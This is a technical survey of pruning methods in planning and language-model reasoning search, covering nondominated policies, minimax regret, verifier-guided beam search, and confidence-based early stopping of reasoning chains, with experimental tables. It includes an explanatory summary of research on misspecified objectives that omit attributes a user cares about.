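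Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, apply this stronger test when the effects of actions are uncertain. The planner then looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the user's answers or expert knowledge limit the possible rewards to a set 𝓡. If f lists how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later steps counting for less, its value under a reward function r is the weighted sum f · r. A policy f is nondominated if

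there is an r in 𝓡 such that f · r ≥ f′ · r for every policy f′.

That is, it is optimal for at least one reward function the planner considers possible. P and Q pass this test, but R fails.

### The linear program

The standard way to find such plans comes from planning under partial observability, where the planner doesn't know which state it is in and assigns a probability b(s) to each state s. A plan can branch on future observations, so even with two actions and two possible observations per step, there are 2³¹, or about two billion, five-step plans.

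Each plan has a vector α of values, with one entry α(s) for each state s it might start in. If b(s) is the probability of starting in s, the plan's expected value is the sum of b(s)α(s) over all states. Roijers and colleagues describe a translation by White and Kim that treats the true objective as a hidden part of the state. The probabilities b then play the same role as the weights on the objectives.

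Zhang and Liu, in *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, give the program that tests a vector α against a set W of other vectors. It chooses the probabilities b and a number x to

maximise x,

subject to Σₛ b(s)α(s) ≥ x + Σₛ b(s)β(s) for every β in W,

with Σₛ b(s) = 1 and every b(s) ≥ 0.

The largest x is the greatest lead that α can have over its strongest rival. If it is zero or negative, the planner can discard α. If it is positive, the solution b is a set of probabilities under which α beats everything in W. Engineers restrict the weights to a range, as with the cost of a breakage, by adding the limits as further constraints.

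For R, the constraints are x ≤ 4 − 10w and x ≤ 4 − 10(1 − w). Adding them gives 2x ≤ −2, so x is at most −1, which it reaches at w = 1/2. R therefore scores at least 1 lower than the better of P and Q under every weighting.

R loses because a coin toss between P and Q has an expected value of 5 under each objective, while R has only 4. In general, a vector fails the linear program exactly when some random mixture of the others is at least as good in every entry. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) calls this the dual view of dominance.

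Each test requires solving a linear program with about as many variables as there are states and as many constraints as there are rival vectors. Zhang and Liu therefore first remove every vector that a single other vector matches or beats in every entry. *Region-Based Incremental Pruning for POMDPs* (2012) notes that this check is fast but can't find all the dominated vectors. For example, it would keep R.

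For an expected-value planner, the losses from repeated pruning don't accumulate over stages. Suppose a longer plan combines one part from each of two sets, and its value is the sum of the parts' values. For any probabilities b, the best combination consists of the best part from each set, so pruning that keeps a best part for every b also keeps a best combination. Zhang and Liu use this property to prune after each step of building longer plans, before the number of combinations grows too large.

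### Planning for the worst case

Removing R is a mistake if the planner wants a plan that does reasonably well whichever objective is true. P and Q are each worth 0 in the worst case, while R is worth 4. If a plan must be worth at least 3 under both objectives to be satisfactory, only R qualifies. The linear program still removes R because it tests only whether a plan is ever the best choice on average.

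Roijers and colleagues give the practical example of a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The third site may not bring in the most money at any prices. The owner may still prefer it because it serves clients who want different minerals, and a weighted sum can't express that preference.

Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret, a less cautious criterion than the worst-case value. A plan's regret under an objective is the best value achievable under that objective minus the plan's value. The planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. P has a regret of 10 if objective 2 is true, and Q has a regret of 10 if objective 1 is true. R has a regret of 6 under either objective, so it is again the best single plan.

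Regan and Boutilier use nondominated policies to compute minimax regret, even though R is not one of them. Their fastest method uses the nondominated set only to find the strongest competitor to the planner's policy, and that competitor is always in the set because it is optimal for some possible reward function. The planner's own policy may be any policy, including one that randomises. An engineer who reused the same pruned set as the list of single plans to choose from would exclude R.

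### Randomising between P and Q

If the planner may randomise, it no longer needs R. Choosing P or Q with equal probability gives an expected value of 5 and an expected regret of 5 under either objective, whereas R gives 4 and 6. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a planner needs the full Pareto front only if the objective may be nonlinear and the planner can't randomise. Otherwise, a set with an optimal policy for every weighting is enough, because mixtures of these policies can replace the rest.

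This conclusion applies to expected values. After the toss, the planner carries out either P or Q, and the result is worth 0 if it picked the wrong one. The coin toss meets the threshold of 3 on average, but the chosen plan meets it only half the time. Changing the odds doesn't help, because it raises the chance of success under one objective and lowers it under the other. Roijers and colleagues also point out that randomising may be inappropriate in some settings, such as choosing a patient's treatment.

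If the planner faces the same choice repeatedly and the values add up, it can alternate between P and Q instead. Choosing P one day and Q the next is worth 10 in total under each objective, while choosing R on both days is worth 8. Roijers and colleagues adapt a similar example from White, in which three actions are worth (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1) at every step. Alternating between the first two beats always taking the third under both objectives, provided that each step counts for more than half as much as the one before. If later steps count for less than that, the objective rewarded second gets a lower total than it would from always taking the third action.

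### The number of survivors

The price of keeping every plan that might be best is that many plans survive. Regan and Boutilier measured this on random problems with 64 states, increasing the number of unknown parameters in the reward function. Each row is an average over 20 problems:

| Unknown reward parameters | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10 | 4.6 seconds |
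| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered much less. Raising it from 4 to 64, with rewards that depended on two attributes, increased the average number of survivors from about 3 to 11. Even 6,116 policies are a tiny fraction of the total, since 64 states with two actions each allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ policies. But the number of survivors grows too quickly for the method to be practical when the objective has dozens of uncertain weights. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) presents a much faster way to find the survivors, though its running time still grows in proportion to their number. If the objective may be nonlinear, the sets become significantly larger still, according to *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019).

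The planner can keep fewer plans if it accepts a small loss. With v between 0 and 5, keeping only B is at most 2 minutes worse than keeping both A and B (at v = 0), while keeping only A could be 13 minutes worse (at v = 5). Regan and Boutilier prove a general version for minimax regret. If, for every possible reward, the best policy in a reduced set is within ε of the best policy overall, then the policy chosen from that set has a maximum regret at most 2ε above the minimum. In their tests with 256 states and six unknown parameters, 500 policies were enough to calculate minimax regret with an error below 2%.

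Asking the user questions can also rule out more plans. If the firm would accept one extra minute to avoid a breakage, v is at least 1, and the planner can drop A. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier both remove and add policies during such questioning. Adding policies matters when the planner starts from a reduced set, because a policy left out because it contributed little over the original range may be important in the narrower one.

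### When the true goal is outside the set

An error in the range of weights may do little harm. If the firm assumes that v is between 1 and 5 but it is really 0.5, the planner returns B at 12 minutes instead of A at 11.5. Leaving out an attribute can be much worse. Suppose v is 4 again, but B crosses a toll bridge, and the firm counts the toll as 5 extra minutes. B's true total is then 17, and D is the best route at 15. The planner still discards D, because B beats it for every v. Every objective ranks B above D only because they all leave out the toll, so the shared ranking is not evidence that B is better.

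*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a system can improve the attributes in its objective at the expense of those left out. In the paper's model, the user cares about L attributes and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. The system's objective includes only J of these attributes, where J < L, and the system keeps changing the world until that objective approaches its highest possible value.

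Under their first theorem, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum if the process converges. Otherwise, the system could take a little more from an omitted attribute and use it to improve a listed one. The second theorem gives conditions under which the user's utility falls below any chosen level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing any attribute to an extreme must eventually be either impossible or not worth the resources it uses. This is typical when returns diminish, because each further gain in a listed attribute is worth less to the user while the losses elsewhere continue.

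The result holds for any continuous objective that increases with each of its J attributes. The average of many such objectives over the same J attributes is also continuous and increases with each attribute, as is the lowest of them, so the result also applies to a planner that maximises either one. Uncertainty about the weights therefore does not protect an attribute that has no weight in any of the objectives.

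Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender. The user's utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, totaling 16, and can't fall below zero. If the system shifts resources evenly to revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each at 7.07 and the other two are at zero. The floor at zero limits the loss. Likewise, a planner choosing from five fixed routes can't do worse than the worst of them.

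The paper considers three remedies, which differ in what they demand of the system and the user:

- The system may keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, if the objective matches the user's preferences with those attributes held fixed. But the system has to protect attributes that nobody has listed. In the example, it would also achieve nothing, because diversity and well-being at 7 leave no resources for improving the other two.
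- The user may revise the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case, even a short run could destroy a lot of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, so the only safe choice would be to switch the system off immediately. If the system never wastes resources, the user can instead list the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement as long as the system changes the world slowly enough for the user to respond. In the example, the user would stop the system when all four attributes reach 5.
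- Combining both ideas leads to an optimal state. At each step, the objective includes only the attributes with the highest and lowest return on resources, and the system holds all the others fixed. This requires the assumptions of both earlier remedies, and the trade-offs must also have a regular shape (the utility function is concave and the resource constraint convex).

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups this analysis with work on limiting how strongly a system optimises, including work on quantilisers, which are planners that choose at random from the better-scoring plans.

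Revising the objective helps a planner only if the alternatives are still available. If the firm notices the toll after the planner has discarded D, correcting the cost of B doesn't restore D. To consider D, the planner must either search again with the toll included or have kept D even though it lost under every objective on the original list.

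## Keeping only the highest-scoring partial chains

If a planner keeps every plan that might be best, the number it keeps depends on how uncertain the objective is. Beam search instead keeps a fixed number of partial chains, whether their scores differ clearly or hardly at all. This makes the amount of computation predictable, but it also means that none of the safety proofs so far applies.

### A rank is not a bound

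Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe the procedure in terms of the number of candidates K and the beam width b. With K = 64 and b = 8, it works as follows:

1. The language model writes 64 possible first steps.
2. The verifier scores each of the 64 partial chains.
3. The search keeps the eight with the highest scores and deletes the other 56.
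4. The model writes eight continuations of each survivor, which makes 64 candidates again.
5. The search repeats the scoring, deleting and writing until all eight chains are complete.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) writes the update in one line, here with b for the beam width:

F_{t+1} = the b highest-scoring members of ⋃ Succ(z), over all z in F_t,

where F_t is the beam after t steps and Succ(z) contains the continuations of chain z. It notes that admissible heuristics can guarantee an optimal solution in classical search, whereas searches over language-model output use learned values only as heuristics.

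A beam search that keeps only the eight highest-scoring partial chains deletes the rest because of their rank. A low rank doesn't show that a chain's best continuation can't beat a plan the search already has, as branch-and-bound requires, or that a retained chain is at least as good, as dominance pruning requires. If the eighth-best chain scores 0.93 and the ninth-best 0.92, the search deletes the ninth, although the verifier rates it highly and could easily be wrong by more than 0.01. On another problem, all 64 chains may score below 0.1, and the search still keeps eight. A rule with a safety margin would keep more than eight chains in the first case, but a beam's width is fixed.

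If the verifier gave 1 to every partial chain that could still lead to a correct solution and 0 to all others, even a beam of width 1 would keep a viable chain, as long as the model wrote at least one at each step. With an imperfect verifier, the search can fail either because the model writes no viable chain or because the verifier ranks all the viable ones too low to keep.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, give a proof for a beam search that scores partial answers by their likelihood under the language model, then uses a learned reward model to choose among the finished answers. The proof relies on a strong assumption about the ranking. At every length t, the first t tokens of the best answer must be at least e^(κt) times as likely as any other beginning of that length, for some fixed κ > 0. This means the score must already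 rank the right beginning first at every step, by a margin that grows with length. He and colleagues also construct a case where this assumption fails and a beam of width 1 loses the best answer with a probability of at least 3/4, however many continuations it samples.

The search must also estimate these likelihoods from samples, which can cause a different failure. In a second constructed case, the model writes each correct token with probability 1/C, and a search that draws up to C²/16 samples at each point loses the best answer at least half the time. For C = 100, even 625 samples can be too few, although they contain the correct token about six times on average. The failure comes from extremely rare tokens. If one appears once in 625 samples, the search estimates its probability at 1/625, which may be far too high, and many such tokens can take the right beginning's place in the beam.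 He and colleagues therefore discard continuations whose estimated probability is below a threshold. Under their assumption about the ranking, the number of samples needed then grows roughly in proportion to C instead of C².

### Average value and best value

Pruning by an error-free score can still discard the best plan if the score measures the wrong quantity. Suppose partial plan X always leads to a result worth 6, while partial plan Y leads to a result worth 10 one time in ten and otherwise to 0. The average value is 6 for X and 1 for Y, so a beam of width 1 that ranks by average value keeps X and discards Y, the only one that can lead to a result worth 10.

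Keeping X is right if the search will write and return only one continuation, but it may be wrong if the search can write several and use an exact check to pick the best. With n continuations of Y, the expected value of the best one is 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). This is 5.7 for eight continuations and 6.1 for nine, so Y is the better choice with nine or more. An average-value score doesn't depend on n, so it undervalues plans like Y most when the search has a large budget.

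Xiang, Snell and colleagues explain in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) that training on sampled continuations produces average-value scores of this kind. If an answer can only be right or wrong, the average is the chance of success, and an exact average would rank every chain that can succeed above every chain that can't. But the labels are estimates, and with the 16 continuations per step that Xiang and colleagues used, a partial chain with a 1% chance of success has an 85% chance (0.99¹⁶) of getting the same label as one that can't succeed.

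Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* that a verifier that judges whether a step is correct can approve steps that don't advance the solution, such as restating the problem or listing the constraints. A beam ranked by step correctness can therefore fill up with error-free chains that make no progress. Fadeeva and colleagues train a second model to predict eventual success, using ten continuations for each partial chain, and combine its score with the verifier's.

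### Survival over many steps

Suppose that at each step, a search that still holds a usable chain has a 98% chance of keeping at least one. The chance that it still has one after ten steps is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. After 30 steps, the limit that Yu and colleagues set for competition problems, the chance is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. To raise that to 90%, the search would have to reduce its chance of losing every usable chain from 2% per step to about 0.35%.

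The calculation assumes the same survival rate at every step and for every problem. If the rate were 100% for half the problems and 96% for the rest, the average at the first step would be 98%, but about 65% of the searches would have a usable chain after 30 steps. The average survival rate rises at later steps because searches on the harder problems tend to fail early. Extrapolating from the first step alone can therefore underestimate how often the search succeeds, or overestimate it if the verifier is less reliable at later steps.

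Widening the beam raises the survival rate, but less than it would if the verifier's errors were independent. If the verifier overrates one false step, it may also overrate paraphrases of that step, and chains with the same mistake can fill the beam. Best-of-N avoids the losses from repeated pruning because it selects only once, among complete answers, but it has to generate every bad chain to the end.

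### Beam search against independent samples

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, where the model writes complete solutions independently. They used two seven-billion-parameter language models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and trained an outcome value model and a PRM for each. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, so the verifier only guided the search and did not select a final answer.

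The search did better when each method produced one solution and worse when each produced 32. The table gives the difference in coverage for DeepSeekMath on MATH, in percentage points, with positive numbers favouring the search. In the last two rows, the training data did not include the level used in the test.

| Test problems | Outcome value, 1 solution | Outcome value, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
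|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

On the easier GSM8K problems, the search trailed by about 10 points with the outcome value model and about 5 with the PRM at 32 solutions. The PRM's poor result on MATH may be partly due to its training data, which Yu and colleagues found noisy and partly unlabelled.

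When the methods are matched by number of finished solutions, the search produces roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling, assuming chains of similar length, because it wrote eight continuations for each chain it kept. This makes its deficit at 32 solutions more serious and its lead at one solution less impressive. In the time the search took to generate the text for one solution, repeated sampling could have written about eight complete ones. With an exact check to pick the correct one, those eight might well have done better. Without such a check, the comparison would depend on how well another method could choose among them.

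To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined searches guided by the outcome value model with K = 64 and b = 8. They counted a partial chain as valid if at least one of several sampled continuations reached the correct answer. In 77.1% to 88.6% of the failed searches, depending on the model and dataset, the search had valid chains at some step and deleted all of them. In the others, the model had written no valid chain at some step. Selection failed most often when few candidates were valid.

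These percentages depend on how many continuations are sampled per chain. A chain that succeeds one time in ten counts as invalid 66% of the time with the four continuations used for GSM8K, and 19% of the time with the 16 used for MATH. Miscounting a valid chain as invalid can hide a selection failure if the chain was deleted, or create the appearance of one if it survived. The size of the net error is therefore unclear, though selection would probably remain the main cause of failure.

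A further test was limited to the first step and raised the number of candidates to as many as 256. More problems then had a valid chain among the candidates, but the share of problems in which the verifier kept one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. The verifier did better when it could judge a complete solution. Yu and colleagues had the model finish each partial chain once and ranked the chains by the verifier's score for the finished version. Across the four settings tested with DeepSeekMath, the share of steps at which a valid chain survived rose by 1.7 to 6.0 percentage points, but the model had to write a full solution for every candidate.

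### When the verifier also picks the answer

Cinquin and colleagues used the verifier as both guide and final judge. They tested one language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with its matching PRM on 23 sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, four chains | 71.9% |
| Beam of one chain, six candidates per step | 71.6% |
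| Majority vote among eight answers | 71.4% |
| Beam of one chain, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

The difference between best-of-8 and the four-chain beam was not statistically significant (p = 0.189), but the beam search generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight independent answers was correct for 79.8% of the problems, so best-of-8 lost about seven percentage points in its final selection. Raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 didn't help the one-chain beam, which suggests that a shortage of candidate steps was not the main problem.

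Greedy best-first search deletes no partial chains, but it did far worse than the methods that delete some, and it completed fewer chains than the other searches. One possible reason is that it ranks chains of different lengths by scores that aren't comparable. A two-step chain has fewer places for a mistake than a ten-step one, so the search may keep returning to short chains. A\* avoids this problem because it ranks partial plans by their estimated total cost, whatever their length. But when Cinquin and colleagues adjusted the score to favour longer chains, accuracy rose only to 48.1%, so either the adjustment was too crude or length isn't the whole explanation.

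The verifier's scores were less informative at earlier steps, where pruning does the most damage. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a chain but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Both correlations may overstate how well the verifier ranks chains for the same problem, which is what beam search requires, because a correlation over many problems can also arise if the verifier gives higher scores to easy problems.

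Beam search also did better in an experiment in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026). A model that solved 30.6% of MATH problems in one attempt solved 51.8% with a four-chain beam and 64 verifier calls, compared with 42.4% with best-of-64 and 44.6% with a majority vote among 64 answers. Yu and colleagues also found that search still did well with small beams. Matching the methods on verifier calls lets best-of-64 generate more text than the beam, because each of its calls scores a complete solution, so the beam's lead does not come from generating more text.

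*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* recommends PRM-guided beam search for hard questions with a small sampling budget. The results for a single solution support using it with a small budget better than they support using it on hard questions. On MATH, the gain was largest at Level 2 and smallest at Level 5, the hardest level, where the search had few valid chains to find.

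### How wide a beam should be

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) varied the beam width and the score while keeping the rest of the search the same. One score was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the language model, so the search preferred more probable text. The other came from a PRM. The test had 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. At beam width k, the search generated k continuations of each of its k chains, giving k² candidates, so width 1 involved no selection.

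| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Beams of width 4 brought gains of 3.4 to 8.9 points with the PRM, but wider beams brought no real gain for any model with perplexity. The two drops under perplexity could be due to chance, since the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. The experiment didn't test any width above 4 or compare the beams with best-of-N using the same amount of compute.

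Dalal and colleagues explain the difference with a model of a single selection. The pool contains one correct candidate and n − 1 wrong ones. The correct one has a true quality that is higher by Δ, the gap. The verifier adds a random error to every score, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the noise. Among m such errors, the largest is typically near the value x that an average of one draw exceeds. For a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls roughly as exp(−x²/(2σ²)), so m × exp(−x²/(2σ²)) = 1 gives

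x ≈ σ√(2 ln m).

The best wrong candidate therefore gets a bonus of about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), simply because it is the luckiest of many. The correct candidate has only one draw and gets no bonus on average. Its expected score is higher if

Δ > σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), or equivalently n < 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)).

Dalal and colleagues treat the right-hand side as the largest useful number of candidates. A beam of width k has k² candidates, so the largest useful width is the square root of the right-hand side, rounded down. If the gap equals the noise, the limit is 2.6 candidates, or width 1. A gap of 2.33 times the noise allows 16 candidates and width 4, and a gap of three times the noise allows 91 candidates and width 9. Small improvements in the verifier should therefore allow much wider beams.

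Even beyond the formula's limit, the search picks the correct candidate more often than a random draw would, so exceeding the limit does not by itself show that searching is harmful. With a gap of 2.33 times the noise, the limit is 16 candidates. Under the same assumptions, the correct candidate gets the highest score about 70% of the time in a pool of that size, compared with 6% for a random draw. With 100 candidates, it still gets the highest score about 44% of the time, compared with 1% for a random draw. This advantage holds for any pool size, because all n candidates would have a 1/n chance if the gap were zero, and raising the correct one's score can only increase its chance. A beam is safer still, because it loses the correct candidate only if at least k wrong ones score higher, as Dalal and colleagues note.

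In their model, the chance of picking the correct candidate falls as the number of candidates grows, because every added candidate is wrong. A language model that writes more steps would normally produce more correct ones too. If a quarter of the candidates are always correct and the gap equals the noise, a random pick is correct 25% of the time. Picking the highest score is correct about 55% of the time with four candidates and 67% with 16, although the formula sets the limit below three.

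A wider search can do worse than a single sample only if the verifier makes a different kind of error, such as strongly overrating a few wrong steps. Suppose half the candidates are correct and score 1, while each wrong one has a 1-in-50 chance of scoring 2 and otherwise scores 0. With four candidates, two of them wrong, the search picks a correct one 96% of the time. With 100 candidates, 50 of them wrong, it does so only 36% of the time, worse than the 50% from a random draw. Perplexity could plausibly cause such errors, since a familiar but false statement can be very predictable.

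As evidence, Dalal and colleagues offer 25 cases in which width 1 gave the correct answer and width 4 gave a wrong one with a better perplexity score. But a search that selects for a score will usually find better scores whether or not it finds better answers. They also did not measure the gap or the noise. They used the accuracy results to infer a limit of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM, so the results are consistent with the formula but don't test it.

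On problems with known answers, engineers can compare the scores of correct and incorrect steps, or check whether a beam width of 2 does better than a width of 1. Dalal and colleagues found that, on biology questions with perplexity as the score, the two best candidates differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections. Such narrow margins suggest that small scoring errors often decide which chain ranks first.

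### Better verifiers and stronger models

More training data can improve a PRM's scoring. Xiang and colleagues trained PRMs on 500, 3,000 and 7,086 questions. Beam search became more accurate and generated less text as the number of questions grew. In best-of-N, however, even the best of these PRMs remained far behind a perfect judge.

The language models in all these experiments were small by 2026 standards, with at most eight billion parameters where the studies give a size. Fadeeva and colleagues used models with 1.5 to 4 billion. The results may not carry over to stronger reasoning models, partly because those models search within a single chain. Xiang and colleagues show examples from OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in which the model checks a result or returns to an earlier point after a mistake. An early mistake then does less harm if the search keeps the chain,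 but a verifier that penalises the mistake may delete the chain before the model can correct it.

### Symbolic checks before the learned score

Some steps can be checked exactly. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the language model write each step in a fixed format that names the operation, its inputs and the result. A program then repeats the calculation and checks the types and units. The search deletes every candidate that fails and ranks the rest with a PRM.

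If the program never rejects a valid step, it preserves every valid chain and can help those chains survive the ranking that follows. Suppose a beam keeps four chains and the only valid candidate ranks sixth. If three of the five above it contain arithmetic errors, removing them moves the valid chain up to third. The combined search still isn't safe, because the PRM could have ranked the valid chain tenth, and removing three chains would then leave it seventh, outside the beam.

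A step can pass the check without being useful. Suppose a problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s, which is 9 joules. A step that calculates the object's momentum as 6 kg·m/s has the right arithmetic and units, but momentum isn't the quantity the problem asks for. Zi and colleagues trained their PRM on such mistakes, which they created by replacing a formula or an input in a correct step and having a program recalculate the result.

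The baseline for this search used a conventional PRM and no symbolic check. At a beam width of 8, this search reached 82.6% accuracy on MATH, compared with 81.0% for the baseline, and used 28% fewer PRM evaluations. Widening its beam to 11 raised accuracy to 83.8% with about the same compute as the baseline. (The paper's text gives a width of 14 for equal compute, but 11 fits the reported reduction.) The two searches also used different PRMs, so the check may not account for the whole gain.

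In a best-of-8 comparison with the same PRM on six sets of problems, adding the check raised average accuracy from 47.8% to 51.5%. The gain may be smaller with an ordinary verifier, because Zi and colleagues trained their PRM to rely on the check for arithmetic errors.

The program may reject valid steps because it accepts a relative error of only 0.00001. If a step gives the circumference of a circle with radius 5 as 31.4 instead of 31.416, the error is 0.05% and the step fails, although many teachers would accept it. Another model extracts the known quantities from the question and gets all of them right in 95.2% of cases. In the remaining cases, the program may also reject a correct calculation because it has the wrong inputs. Zi and colleagues don't report how often the check rejects valid steps.

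If such errors were independent, generating more candidates would help. If the program had a 1% chance of rejecting each valid step, a valid 30-step chain would pass every check with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, and other valid chains might replace the rejected ones. But if the program rejects every rounded result, more candidates help only if some of them avoid rounding.

A checker can avoid some of these losses by abstaining when it can't evaluate a step. The operations in Zi and colleagues' library cover 94.2% of the steps in their test data, and the PRM alone scores the rest. In geometry, the checker abstained on 38.5% of steps, and accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 68.3% for a standard PRM. In algebra and calculus, it abstained on only 4.2%, and accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.6%. If the model repeatedly fails to follow the required format, the system lets it write a free-form solution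 and keeps that as a low-priority candidate, so a formatting failure doesn't remove the only correct answer.

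## Stopping reasoning chains early, with and without a stated error rate

Beam search deletes partial chains after every step and branches the ones it keeps. Many systems instead have the model write dozens or hundreds of chains independently and vote among their answers, which takes a lot of compute. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that voting among 512 chains raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. The 511 extra chains per problem took 100 million tokens.

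A program can avoid generating much of this text by cutting off chains that look unpromising. It can also end a single chain once further reasoning is unlikely to improve the answer. Most such rules rely on a signal with no guaranteed error rate. Statistical calibration can add a stated error rate, but that rate holds only for cases like those used in the calibration, and only when errors are judged by the same kind of labels.

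### Cutting chains when confidence drops

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fu and colleagues define the confidence at position i as

C_i = −(1/k) Σ log P_i(j),

where the sum runs over the k most probable tokens. The value is high when the model gives the alternatives to its first choice very low probabilities. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a confidence of 2.31, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.69. The program averages this over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, and a chain's score is the lowest average it reaches. Sharp drops often coincide with phrases such as "wait" and "think again".

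For each new problem, the model first writes 16 complete chains. The program sets a confidence threshold that the top 10% of these chains reach, or the top 90% in a more cautious version. It then stops any further chain as soon as its window average falls below the threshold. The program takes a vote among the finished chains, giving more weight to confident ones, and stops drawing chains once one answer has a large enough share. According to Fu and colleagues, this uses up to 84.7% fewer tokens than full voting with no loss of accuracy.

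The cut is safe as measured by the score itself. A running minimum can never rise, so a chain that drops below the threshold would fail the filter however it continued. Branch-and-bound relies on the same reasoning. But the guarantee applies only to confidence, because the program has no information about which of the 16 chains were right.

The threshold is also imprecise. With 16 chains, the 10% mark lies near the score of the second most confident chain. If the chains are independent, an average of about 12% of further chains will stay above that score, but the share for any one problem could easily be 3% or 22%.

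How well confidence identifies correct chains depends on the model and the problems. In the following test, the models finished all 512 chains, and the program then filtered the chains by the model's confidence over the last 2,048 tokens of each. HMMT is another mathematics competition.

| Model | Problems | Majority vote | Top 90% by confidence | Top 10% by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 81.3% | 87.4% |
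| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Keeping only the top 10% of chains raised accuracy by 14 points in one case and lowered it by 4 in another. Fu and colleagues warn that a vote among very few chains can go wrong if the model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. The paper's headline result of 99.9% involves no saving in tokens, because the filter needs complete chains.

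### A trained token that scores the first 2,048 tokens

Confidence is a fixed formula, so it can't adapt to the mistakes a particular model makes. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (Bi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains a signal called STOP instead. The model writes the first 2,048 tokens of 64 chains, then pauses. The program appends a few special tokens to each chain, and a small add-on network turns the model's internal state at those tokens into a score between 0 and 1. The model then completes the eight highest-scoring chains. The add-on is active only during scoring, so it doesn't change how the model reasons.

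Bi and colleagues created the training labels by sampling 32 continuations of each beginning, a common method for PRMs. They used only problems that the model solved in 4 to 28 of 32 attempts, because problems it almost always or almost never solved give little basis for telling good beginnings from bad ones.

They compared STOP with three other signals: similarity between the chains' texts, a separate PRM, and the model's raw confidence. The table shows the average accuracy of the chains kept for GPT-OSS-20B, so discarding 56 chains at random would not change the accuracy on average. BRUMO is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. They did not test the PRM on GPQA.

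| Problems | All 64 chains | Text similarity | PRM | Confidence | STOP | Tokens saved by STOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.3% | 73.3% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 69% |
| AIME 2025 | 71.0% | 69.2% | 69.2% | 70.8% | 75.4% | 72% |
| BRUMO 2025 | 68.0% | 69.2% | 66.3% | 67.9% | 70.0% | 68% |
| HMMT 2025 | 48.1% | 45.8% | 45.4% | 46.3% | 52.9% | 76% |
| GPQA | 65.6% | 66.4% | – | 68.4% | 77.5% | 48% |

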